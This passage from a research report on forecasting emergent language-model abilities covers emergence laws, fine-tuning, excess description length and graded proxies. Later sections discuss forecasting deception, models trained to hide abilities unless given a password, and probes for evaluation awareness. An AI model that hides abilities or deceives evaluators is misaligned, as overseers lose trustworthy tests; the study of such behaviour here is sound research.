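The main tests used OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's first LLaMA models. Its developers released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, so Snell and colleagues did not have to pretrain anything. They fitted the law to six to nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find the true emergence points. Besides MMLU and GSM8K, the tasks were CommonsenseQA, which asks multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. The method needs many small training runs. MMLU took 78 (six checkpoints times 13 training sets) and CoLA took 189, not counting the runs used to choose settings.

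When the fit included all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, every prediction fell within the 0.1-nat tolerance. Snell and colleagues then removed the latest checkpoints to see how early the method could still succeed. They measured the lead by dividing the compute of the first model to show the ability by that of the strongest model in the fit. The table converts each lead into time using Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows five-fold each year.

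| Task | Predicted emergence point (nats) | True emergence point (nats) | Longest lead in compute | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times | 5 months |

The GSM8K lead of 3.9 times depends on discounting one failed prediction. With three checkpoints removed, the prediction missed by 0.110 nats, just outside the tolerance, but with four removed it succeeded again. Snell and colleagues treat the miss as noise and count the success with four removed. Counting back only as far as the first miss would cut the lead to about 1.3 times.

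Other errors were much larger. On CommonsenseQA, removing only the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. By comparison, the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 are only about 0.25 nats apart. The method's uncertainty estimate did not reveal the problem, since it put 95 percent of its probability more than 0.85 nats from the true point. A forecaster might reject such an extreme answer as implausible, but would then have no forecast. The error also depended on which training examples were chosen. Snell and colleagues drew two random subsets at each data size, and on CommonsenseQA a fit to one set of draws missed by 1.557 nats while a fit to the other missed by 0.035.

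Even the successful predictions had error bars that were too narrow. The 90 percent intervals contained the true point of emergence on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA but not on MMLU or CoLA. The CoLA miss is more worrying for early warning, because the ability emerged in models weaker than the interval's lower end.

The researchers also compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed mainly in their training text. Losses on different training texts are not comparable, so they measured both versions' loss on the same held-out web text. Using the law, they correctly predicted that the second version would rise above chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. The predicted points were off by 0.028 and 0.007 nats. A developer could use such forecasts to choose between data sets before paying to train a large model.

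All these tests used one pretraining run per model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, 2025) found that random variation between runs affects predictions from scale even when the measure is continuous, and the scattered timing that Baherwani and colleagues saw supports this. The close match between OpenLLaMA's three sizes is some evidence that scores on broad benchmarks vary less than scores on a single narrow skill. The hinge also assumes that a model keeps an ability once it acquires it. Howe found an exception in the smallest Pythia model, where a score for the attention pattern behind copying fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training.

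### A forecast that nobody could check

To test the method closer to the 2024 frontier, Snell and colleagues applied it to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Llama 2 solved 0.04 percent of them at 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.16 percent at 70 billion. As before, fine-tuning made the corner visible, and the corner moved with the amount of data. The extrapolated emergence point was a loss of 1.36 nats, below the largest model's loss of about 1.50.

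To express this as a model size, the researchers fitted a scaling law to the losses of four Llama 2 models, which they read off a graph in Meta's paper. They estimated about 325 billion parameters, with an interval of 250 to 500 billion. Another method of estimating the uncertainty gave a wider interval of 225 to 830 billion. With the same number of training tokens, a 325-billion-parameter model would need 4.6 times the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model, equivalent to about 11 months of growth in compute.

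Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size. The forecast applied only to the Llama 2 training recipe, so results on APPS from the later and larger Llama 3.1 405B would not test it, because Meta trained that model on different data and much more of it. The fit also used only three models, the minimum needed to locate a hinge.

### Does the shift appear elsewhere?

The best independent evidence comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025). The paper studied 56 base models from many families, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and measured the emergence point in training compute instead of loss. Among models trained before November 2023, the emergence point on MMLU was 1.3 × 10²² FLOP without fine-tuning. It fell to 5.6 × 10²¹ after fine-tuning on 6,400 examples, 1.1 × 10²¹ after 16,000 and 5.6 × 10²⁰ after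 64,000, a 23-fold reduction. The examples came from other multiple-choice tests, so the models were learning the kind of task and not the answers to MMLU.

These results support the shift but also show how much the extrapolation depends on the curve's shape. Increasing the data from 6,400 to 64,000 examples lowered the emergence point tenfold. If that trend continued down to a prompt with five examples, the predicted emergence point would be about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 500 times too high. The curve must therefore flatten at small amounts of data, which the emergence law allows when its exponent a is above 1. But a forecaster whose smallest useful data set had 6,400 examples would have little evidence about where the flattening begins.

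Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also identify a problem with the benchmark scores being forecast. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task data, both differences nearly disappeared, because the older models gained a lot and the newer ones very little. The likely explanation is that developers had begun to include test-like material in pretraining. On MMLU, the older models trailed in large part because they were worse at answering multiple-choice questions. When the researchers scored the likelihood of each answer separately, without listing the options, the newer models' advantage on MMLU also disappeared.

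If developers add data relevant to an ability when pretraining the next generation of models, an emergence law fitted to the previous generation would predict that the ability emerges later than it actually does. The law would still describe what the old training recipe would have produced, but that may be of little use to anyone preparing for the next model.

Software engineering shows a similar pattern. According to *Skywork-SWE* (2025), fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.4 to 38.0 percent. *MindForge*, a 2026 project that fine-tuned the newer Qwen3.6-27B on records of an AI agent building programs, reports a gain of only 5 points on the same benchmark. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different training data, but a newer model that has already had much of the relevant training has less to gain. MindForge's fine-tuning added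 31 points on a less familiar task, translating code repositories into Rust.

*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* applies the emergence law to SWE-bench, the benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B on varying amounts of data and raised success from 5 percent to as much as 44 percent. The fitted law matched the results closely, with R² of 0.95 for Llama and 0.99 for Qwen. These figures cover only the two small models, and the paper presents predicting larger models only as a possible use of the method. The 5 percent baseline also suggests that the ability had already begun to appear, which makes prediction easier than it was on APPS.

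A forecaster could avoid extrapolating to a few-example prompt by predicting what models will do after fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend fitting scaling laws to models that have all had the same task training, and mention safety as one reason to care about such specialised models. On MMLU, this raised the share of variation in scores that compute explained from 63 to 95 percent. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that larger base models often scored below smaller ones, while the best scores after ordinary post-training rose much more steadily with compute. The gap between base and post-trained models was small on tests of knowledge and large in mathematics and instruction following. Performance after further training may also be the better thing to predict for dangerous abilities, because developers train nearly all their models further before release, and anyone who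 obtains the weights can do the same.

### Surfacing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning can improve a score by bringing out an ability the model already has or by teaching it a new one. Snell and colleagues did not know which explained their results, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the question as unresolved. The difference matters for safety because anyone who can do a little fine-tuning can already use a dangerous ability that only needs bringing out. A forecast that models will show that ability in ten months with prompting alone would come too late.

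Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to tell the two apart. Accuracy is not enough, since surfacing and teaching can start from the same score and end at the same score. Instead they measure how much information the model absorbs from the fine-tuning data. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss on the correct answer. They add up these losses and subtract the loss that the finished model would have on the same number of new examples:

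EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model has learned from it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final average loss on unseen data. The result, excess description length, is in bits if the losses are measured in bits.

Suppose two models each start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and finish at 0.1 bits after 100 examples. The first drops to 0.1 after one example. Its losses add up to 2 + 99 × 0.1 = 11.9 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 1.9 bits. The second improves steadily throughout, so its losses add up to about 105 bits and its EDL is about 95. The first model probably already had the ability and only needed to be shown the task, while the second had to learn the ability. If the answers were random, a model could memorise them without getting better at new ones, and its expected EDL would be zero.

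Teaching can also follow a distinctive pattern over time. If a task combines 50 separate pieces of knowledge and each example covers one at random, a model needs about 225 examples on average to see every piece at least once. Until then it may fail to generalise, and the information it gains per example can rise as it nears full coverage. A change of format can obscure this pattern, because a model quickly learns to write "The answer is" before its answer and so appears to absorb a lot at the start. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

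Those are simplified models of learning, but experiments gave similar results. *Bits That Count* tested EDL across several model families and kinds of task, including arithmetic and multi-step reasoning. Surfacing an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. A forecaster could calculate EDL from the same fine-tuning runs that an emergence law needs, because the calculation requires only the losses from the first pass through the data and a final test.

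Much of the evidence suggests that ordinary fine-tuning brings out abilities a model already has rather than teaching it new ones. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it. Snell and colleagues had a compatible result on MMLU, where a very restricted update to the weights moved the emergence point about as far as full fine-tuning did, though learning a short prompt prefix with the weights frozen hardly moved it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning improves abilities mainly by strengthening mechanisms the model already has.

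Yet the emergence point kept shifting as the fine-tuning data grew to thousands of examples, which is hard to explain if one or two examples can bring out an ability. Perhaps the weakest models have only parts of the ability and need more teaching than the strong ones. The emergence law would then describe how better pretraining gradually replaces fine-tuning data. That would explain why the shift is orderly, but the forecast would hold only while pretraining keeps supplying the same missing parts.

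Researchers have a similar dispute about reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Many recent studies conclude that it only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. One test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training merely favours existing solutions, pass@k should not improve when k is large. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports that pass@k at large k did improve on competition mathematics when the training task included incorrect draft solutions. The paper calls this an expansion of the model's abilities but elsewhere describes it as bringing out reasoning that was already present, so even a clear gain may not settle whether training created an ability or revealed one.

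### What a forecast of deception or research automation would require

No known follow-up to Snell and colleagues fits an emergence law to deception, the abilities deception needs, or research judgement. The SWE-bench study comes closest, because repairing software is part of the implementation work in research.

A forecaster would need training examples, probably at least several hundred. Theory of mind is fairly easy to cover with invented puzzles about who believes what. Strategic deception is harder because few verified cases exist to copy. For research judgement, a single example may be a decision that took months to prove wise or unwise. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to prepare models for a task without labelled training examples. With this method, model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks agreed about as well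 as they did with ordinary fine-tuning. The study looked at rankings, not emergence points, so the method is at best a possible substitute for fine-tuning on labelled examples.

Howe's method of watching for an internal precursor needs no training examples of the behaviour. In the public model OLMo-2, the precursor to copying was present after 1 billion training tokens, and the ability appeared by the checkpoint at 21 billion. In OLMo-1, the figures were 8 and 12 billion. No precursor is yet known for strategic deception or research judgement.

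The forecaster would also need many checkpoints. These are public for OpenLLaMA, Pythia and OLMo, but outsiders rarely get intermediate checkpoints of a frontier model, so in practice only its developer could run the method. Even the developer would have a problem, because pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Two models with the same loss may differ greatly as agents if one has had much more reinforcement learning, but the emergence law predicts the same performance for both.

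Fine-tuning must also be able to improve performance on the task. The SWE-bench results are encouraging for implementation, although Snell and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may work less well when an agent has to combine many skills. Situational awareness poses a different problem, because a model fine-tuned on questions about its own training and deployment can simply learn the answers. Its higher score would then be weak evidence of when larger models will infer such facts on their own.

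For deception, the hardest part is showing that fine-tuning changed the model's ability rather than its willingness. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities unless given a password, and found that fine-tuning was the most effective way to recover those abilities without it. A jump after fine-tuning on deceptive examples could likewise mean that the model had become willing to use an ability it already had. EDL would not show which had changed, since making a model willing may take as little information as surfacing a hidden ability.

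One remedy would be to keep willingness to deceive as constant as possible. The forecaster could instruct every model to mislead an opponent in a game, and count how often the opponent forms the intended false belief when the model tries. A comparison group could be fine-tuned on examples of following such instructions badly. If that group improved as much as the group that saw skilful deception, the gain would come from compliance. Without such a control, an emergence law could predict that prompted models will begin to deceive at a certain loss even though they are already able to, or even though they have no tendency to do so at any loss.

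## Can a finer measure show progress while the score is still near zero?

Fine-tuning raises a weak model's score by changing the model. A forecaster can also leave the model unchanged and grade its answers on a finer scale than pass or fail, called a continuous proxy. If models that all score zero still get closer to the right answer as they grow, the proxy would show a trend long before the pass rate does, and the forecaster could extrapolate it. This helps only if the weak models really are improving and if improvement on the proxy eventually shows up in the outcome that matters.

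### How marking can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers mark answers, not from sudden changes in the models. If a model's loss on one token of an answer is L, its chance of getting that token right is p = e^(−L), which rises smoothly as L falls. Many tests give a mark only if every token is right. For an answer of n tokens with independent errors, the chance of a mark is

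accuracy ≈ pⁿ

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 6.0 | 0.0008 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.0 | 0.12 |
| 0.97 | 0.030 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

On a test of 200 such questions, the weakest model would score exactly zero about 85 percent of the time, even though it gets most tokens right. The expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily over the same range. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge is not true, but it reproduces the shape of published jumps.

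"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether a finer measure would show steadier progress in four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On longer answers, accuracy jumped as the models grew. Scoring the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, showed smooth improvement. With many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on ordinary accuracy, so some of the near-zero scores had come from tests too short to detect a low success rate.

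They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks with 39 preferred ways of scoring. More than 92 percent of the abilities previously listed as emergent appeared under two of these. One gives a mark if the correct option has the highest probability, and the other if the output matches the target exactly. The researchers also created jumps deliberately. For example, an image classifier that improved smoothly seemed to gain an ability suddenly when they counted only the sets in which it labelled every image correctly.

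This is strong evidence that the way answers are marked can produce a jump in scores. It is weaker evidence about any particular ability, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo explicitly leave open that models can have emergent abilities. They also had the large models' results when they drew their smooth curves, so they did not test whether a forecaster could have predicted those results from the small models alone.

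### What the main proxies measure

The most direct proxy is the probability of the correct answer. For a written answer, the forecaster multiplies the probabilities the model gives to each token of a reference solution, or adds their logarithms. In the 20-token example, the total log probability rises from −7.1 to −2.1 to −0.6 as the models improve. The gain between the first two models is large, though a short test might show none. But many tasks have more than one correct solution, and a model that writes a different working program may give the reference program a very low probability.

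Repeated sampling avoids this problem by checking what the model produces. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, PassUntil, in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. A model attempts each question until it has passed r times, and the score is r/K, where K is the number of attempts. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped at about 100,000 attempts. A model that passes once in 50,000 attempts would score zero on almost any normal test, but PassUntil can distinguish it from one that passes once in 5,000. The estimate for a single question is very noisy with so few passes, so the method depends on averaging over many questions.

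If the loss on each token of the answer falls towards zero as a power of model size, the pass rate should follow

PU ≈ exp(−c · N^(−α))

where PU is the PassUntil score, N is the number of parameters, and c and α come from the fit. Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line. Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the pass rates of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. One forecast used the average score on each task. The other fitted a separate curve to each question, using the loss on the reference answer to help with questions the small models almost never passed.

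| Task and training data | Actual pass rate | Forecast from average score | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and general text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, code and general text | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, code and general text | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The near-perfect result in the first row is the best of four. On Emoji Movie, where models guess a film from emojis, the question-by-question forecast was 19 percent too high. The forecasts are still impressive, since ordinary tests can barely detect the rates they predict. But they extrapolate only a short way. The largest model used about 2.6 times the compute of the largest one in the fit, or about seven months of growth if compute grows five-fold a year. The formula for HumanEval with code-only training is exp(−3.54 · N^(−0.29)),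 with N in billions. It reaches 50 percent at about 280 billion parameters, which is a much longer extrapolation than any Hu and colleagues tested.

PassUntil also needs tasks that a model cannot pass by guessing. On a four-option test, guessing alone scores 25 percent, which hides an improvement of one in 100,000.

For long tasks, another proxy is a milestone score, the share of a task's stages that a model completes. It starts rising much earlier than the completion rate for the whole task. Suppose a task has ten stages, each of which depends on the one before. A model with a 60 percent chance of completing each stage finishes the task 0.6 percent of the time but completes 15 percent of the stages on average. At 80 percent per stage, it finishes 11 percent of the time and completes 36 percent of the stages. At 95 percent, it finishes 60 percent of the time and completes 76 percent of the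 stages.

This assumes that all the stages are equally hard. If nine stages are easy and a tenth is beyond every current model, milestone scores can climb to 90 percent while no model finishes the task. Hu and colleagues proved a related result, though they did not test milestone scores. If the success rate at each step follows their formula, success on the whole task improves more and more slowly relative to that formula, because easy steps drive the early gains and the hardest steps limit the later ones. A forecaster should therefore fit the stages separately and focus most on the one that models fail most often.

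Pretraining loss is the easiest proxy to obtain, since developers already measure it. Forecasters can use it to predict performance on a particular task only if they know how scores on that task change with loss, and for some tasks scores do not change at all until loss is quite low.

### Jumps that survive a finer measure

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and a Chinese counterpart of each), models of every size stayed near chance until loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to improve.

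Loss can fall smoothly as models grow even if an ability begins only when loss reaches a threshold η. If loss follows L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is model size, the ability appears at N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α). The loss curve has no kink at that size, and η cannot be identified from it.

To test whether the threshold came from how answers were scored, Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart by the probability the model gave the correct option. That probability also stayed flat until about the same loss. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so that lower is better, did improve before the threshold. But the improvement was misleading, because a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in its guesses. A model that puts 70 percent on one of four options chosen at random and 10 percent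 on each of the others averages 1.02, while one that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. The models in the study did no better than 0.75 until they passed the threshold.

Snell and colleagues also found emergence on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, even with a measure based on probability. But all three of these benchmarks are multiple-choice. A model that has not learned how lettered options work will give each of four letters a probability of about 25 percent, however well it could answer the question in another format. Some of the jump may therefore come from models learning the format. That would fit the finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that training on other multiple-choice tests moved the emergence point on MMLU.

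That reply does not cover every case. In the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied, the probability of the right token jumped on a task that was not multiple choice. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a more basic counterexample, a retrieval problem that a transformer (the design behind most language models) cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. No marking scheme can turn that limit into partial success at the full task. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps and leave others.

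Finer measurement can also reveal acceleration that a forecaster would otherwise miss. Hu and colleagues ran PassUntil on eight BIG-Bench tasks that require models to follow deliberately strange patterns. On five of them, pass rates increasingly exceeded the predictions of the formula that had worked elsewhere, so extending the early trend would have predicted the ability too late. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, which left the shape of the trend unclear. Hu and colleagues suggest that a better internal method of solving the task takes over as models grow, but they describe their test of this explanation as superficial. Each task also had only 20 questions.

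Snell and colleagues point out that many outcomes that matter to policymakers are all-or-nothing. Even a perfectly smooth proxy may be of limited use for predicting them. A forecaster can predict the proxy and convert it to the outcome, but the conversion magnifies errors. Suppose a future model is forecast to get each token right 95 percent of the time, give or take two percentage points. If an answer passes only when every token is right, the predicted pass rate runs from 23 to 54 percent for a 20-token answer. For a 100-token answer, it runs from 0.07 to 4.8 percent, a range of nearly 70-fold.

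### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explained why smoother measures had not made multiple-choice scores predictable. Some of them had argued a year earlier that emergence might be a mirage. They traced the calculation from raw probabilities to accuracy, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

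To score a multiple-choice question, the evaluator takes the probability that the model gives the correct option out of everything it could write, divides it by the total probability of all the listed options, and checks whether the correct option has the largest share. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2 percent and three wrong options 1 percent each. The correct option has a 40 percent share, so the answer counts as right. A larger model gives the correct option 4 percent, one wrong option 5 percent, and the other two 1 percent each. The probability of the correct option has doubled, but its share has dropped to 36 percent and is no longer the largest, so the answer counts as wrong.

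Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how strongly the score on each question correlated with compute. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions when they used the log probability of the correct option. It was above 0.75 for only 40 percent when they used the correct option's share of the total probability given to the listed options. Converting that share to a Brier score changed little, but converting it to accuracy weakened the correlations further. Fluctuations in the probabilities of wrong answers do not cancel out over a whole benchmark, because their effect depends on whether any one wrong answer becomes more probable than the correct one.

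The Brier score is continuous but did not restore predictability, which weakens the claim that a continuous measure does. A forecaster could also try to predict the probability of each wrong answer. These probabilities tend to rise with the probability of the correct answer, but for any given probability of the correct answer they vary by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues leave open whether anyone can extrapolate these probabilities accurately.

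### How often do ordinary tasks improve smoothly?

Most forecasting studies choose a few tasks, so it is hard to know how typical their successes are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) classified how performance related to loss on 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, showed smooth, predictable improvement, meaning that plotting performance against a simple transformation of the loss gave nearly a straight line.

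The other 28 tasks were hard to forecast for different reasons. As loss improved, performance got worse on inverse scaling tasks and changed direction on nonmonotonic ones. Noisy tasks improved overall, but the results were too scattered for a fitted line to be much use. Trendless tasks showed no clear relationship between loss and performance. Performance on breakthrough tasks was flat at first and then rose along an S-shaped curve, the pattern usually called emergence. Emergence is therefore only one of the ways a forecast can fail, and a better measure of near-zero success would not help with a task on which larger models do worse.

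Lourie, Hu and Cho classified the shapes of curves and did not score predictions, so the 61 percent that failed this test is not exactly the failure rate of forecasts. A forecaster can also fit an S-curve to a breakthrough task once the rise has begun. But someone who assumed smooth improvement on well-known benchmarks without checking would have been wrong more often than right.

The classification also depends on seemingly harmless choices, such as which held-out text, or validation data, researchers use to compare models' losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both groups followed the same curve when the validation data came from C4. When the validation data was code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss. This is probably because C4 contains little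 code, so a model trained on it has a high loss on code even if its everyday English is excellent.

On CoQA, which tests conversational question answering, the ranking reversed completely when the validation data changed. The models trained on RedPajama reached good scores at a higher loss when loss was measured on C4, but the models trained on C4 did so when it was measured on code. Neither set of validation data is the correct one, so a developer could choose either training collection depending on which set they used.

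Results also differed between research groups. Performance on CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another, which used a different model design, different prompts and a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in the second study because the models tested there covered too narrow a range of loss. All this evidence comes from two projects. Lourie, Hu and Cho expect that better technique may make such forecasts more reliable. For now, a forecaster has to establish that a task scales predictably in the exact setting of interest, which is impossible in advance for an ability that no model has shown.

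### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

Pretraining loss would be a much better proxy if models with the same loss always had the same abilities. Du and colleagues found that they did when the models had the same training text, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and design. In the 2026 paper *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a broader claim, which they credit to earlier work. They write that models pretrained on the same data have equal capabilities at equal loss, even if they differ in size, design, tokenizer or training settings. They checked this on two transformer designs, whose scores on several easy benchmarks fell on a common curve when plotted against loss.

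If that holds, a forecaster can predict loss from compute and then ability from loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues show that loss can be predicted from surprisingly small models, but only after careful tuning. They fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Such a search is practical because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Poor tuning at small sizes might also explain some past failures to find smooth trends.

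Even well-tuned laws became unreliable further beyond the data. Laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs per model size agreed near the data but then diverged, because each implied a very different loss at unlimited scale. Predicting ability is harder than predicting loss, because a given loss can be matched to a level of ability only after some model has reached that loss and been tested. Below the lowest loss reached so far, the correspondence means that differently designed models will gain an ability at the same loss, but it can't be used to predict what that loss will be.

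The condition about data is also hard to meet, because developers regularly change their data between generations. Lourie, Cho and colleagues stress that changing the data breaks the correspondence.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, questioned the use of average loss for a different reason. Two models with the same average loss can differ greatly on individual tokens. They trained a small neural network to forecast a model's benchmark accuracy from its probabilities on 256,000 tokens and its accuracy so far. They used data from 144 public pretraining runs, covering 24 data sets and 66 tasks. After seeing the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted accuracy over the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. S-shaped scaling laws had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true future loss, which would be unknown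 in a real forecast.

The older formulas did especially badly on new model families, where their errors were about four times as high as on repeat runs of familiar models. The network did better on new families and on tasks that were not in its training data, and its 80 percent intervals contained the outcome 77.6 percent of the time. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the S-shaped laws.

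However, about 90 percent of the gain came from replacing the fixed formula with a network that used the past accuracy curve, and only about 10 percent came from the finer measure of loss based on token probabilities. That is discouraging for forecasts made before an ability emerges, because an accuracy curve that has stayed at chance contains little information. Hu, Pan and colleagues also tested the method only on classification tasks. Because it needs a run that is already under way, a developer could use it to predict how a model in training is likely to turn out, but not to get a warning before training starts.

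### Which parts of deception and research can be graded?

Several abilities that deception needs have natural graded measures. For theory of mind, a tester can ask what a character in a story believes and record the probability the model assigns to the right answer, preferably an answer in its own words rather than a lettered option. For reasoning without visible working, the tester can forbid written steps and increase the number of steps a problem requires until the model fails. Evaluation awareness can be measured by the probability a model gives to being in a test, or by the score of a probe that reads its internal activity.

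Successful deception is harder to grade. A listener's belief can shift by degrees, but an investigation either exposes a lie or doesn't. If a model has to answer 20 questions without contradicting its story, and each answer is consistent 97 percent of the time, it succeeds about 54 percent of the time, as in the 20-token example. The share of consistent answers would then be a useful early measure. This calculation would probably overestimate the model's success rate, since a good investigator follows up weak answers.

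Repeated sampling could in principle detect deception that succeeds once in 100,000 samples, but it needs a judge that almost never makes mistakes. A judge that wrongly reports success once in 1,000 samples would produce 100 false successes for every real one. The pass rate also depends on how often the model tries to deceive. A model that succeeds half the time when it tries, but tries in only one of every 1,000 samples, has a pass rate of 0.05 percent. That rate could rise because the model became more willing to deceive, even if its ability did not change.

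The implementation part of research has many graded measures. A computer can count how many tests a program passes, or record whether an agent has loaded the data, reproduced a baseline and completed a training run. An improvement to a training method can also be graded by its compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need for the same result. These measures can still mislead if one unsolved stage blocks the whole project.

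Experiment design has only a partial measure. A tester can ask a model to give probabilities for the possible results of an experiment and score them against the actual results, but predicting a result is different from choosing the experiment that would settle a question. Judgement has no obvious graded measure. Experts can rate a proposed research direction out of ten, but their ratings measure how promising it looks, not how it turns out. Knowledge of the field is easy to test but is a doubtful substitute for judgement, since GPT-5.4's good knowledge of scientific mechanisms did not help it predict which advances would happen.

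## Do the abilities that deception needs grow predictably?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) published a scaling law for evaluation awareness, one of the abilities that deception needs. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, they reported that it rises as a power of model size across open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote that the law makes it possible to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models, although no model in their study deceived anyone. A reliable forecast of evaluation awareness alone would still be valuable to anyone who relies on safety tests. But the law is based on fewer models than it first appears, and a later study of other model families found quite different patterns.

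### Looking for evaluation awareness inside a model

A tester can ask a model whether it is being tested, but the answer depends on how well the model follows instructions and whether it answers honestly. Chaudhary and colleagues instead examined models' internal activity, using a method that Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues had applied to one 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If a model represents tests differently from real use, its activations should differ between the two. A probe is a simple formula used to detect that difference.

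The researchers built their probes from 203 pairs of synthetic prompts, one side of each pair pointing to a test and the other to ordinary use. One prompt, for example, asks whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation. At every layer they averaged the activations for each side and took the difference:

v = (μ_test − μ_deploy) / ‖μ_test − μ_deploy‖

Here μ_test and μ_deploy are the two averages, and dividing by the length of their difference gives v a length of 1. The researchers scored a new prompt by measuring how far each token's activations pointed along v and averaging the results.

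The new prompts came from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published in 2024 to test what language models know about themselves and their circumstances. The relevant part has 200 prompts from evaluations and 200 from deployment. Some look ordinary, such as a request for a lecture on the critical path method, a technique for planning projects.

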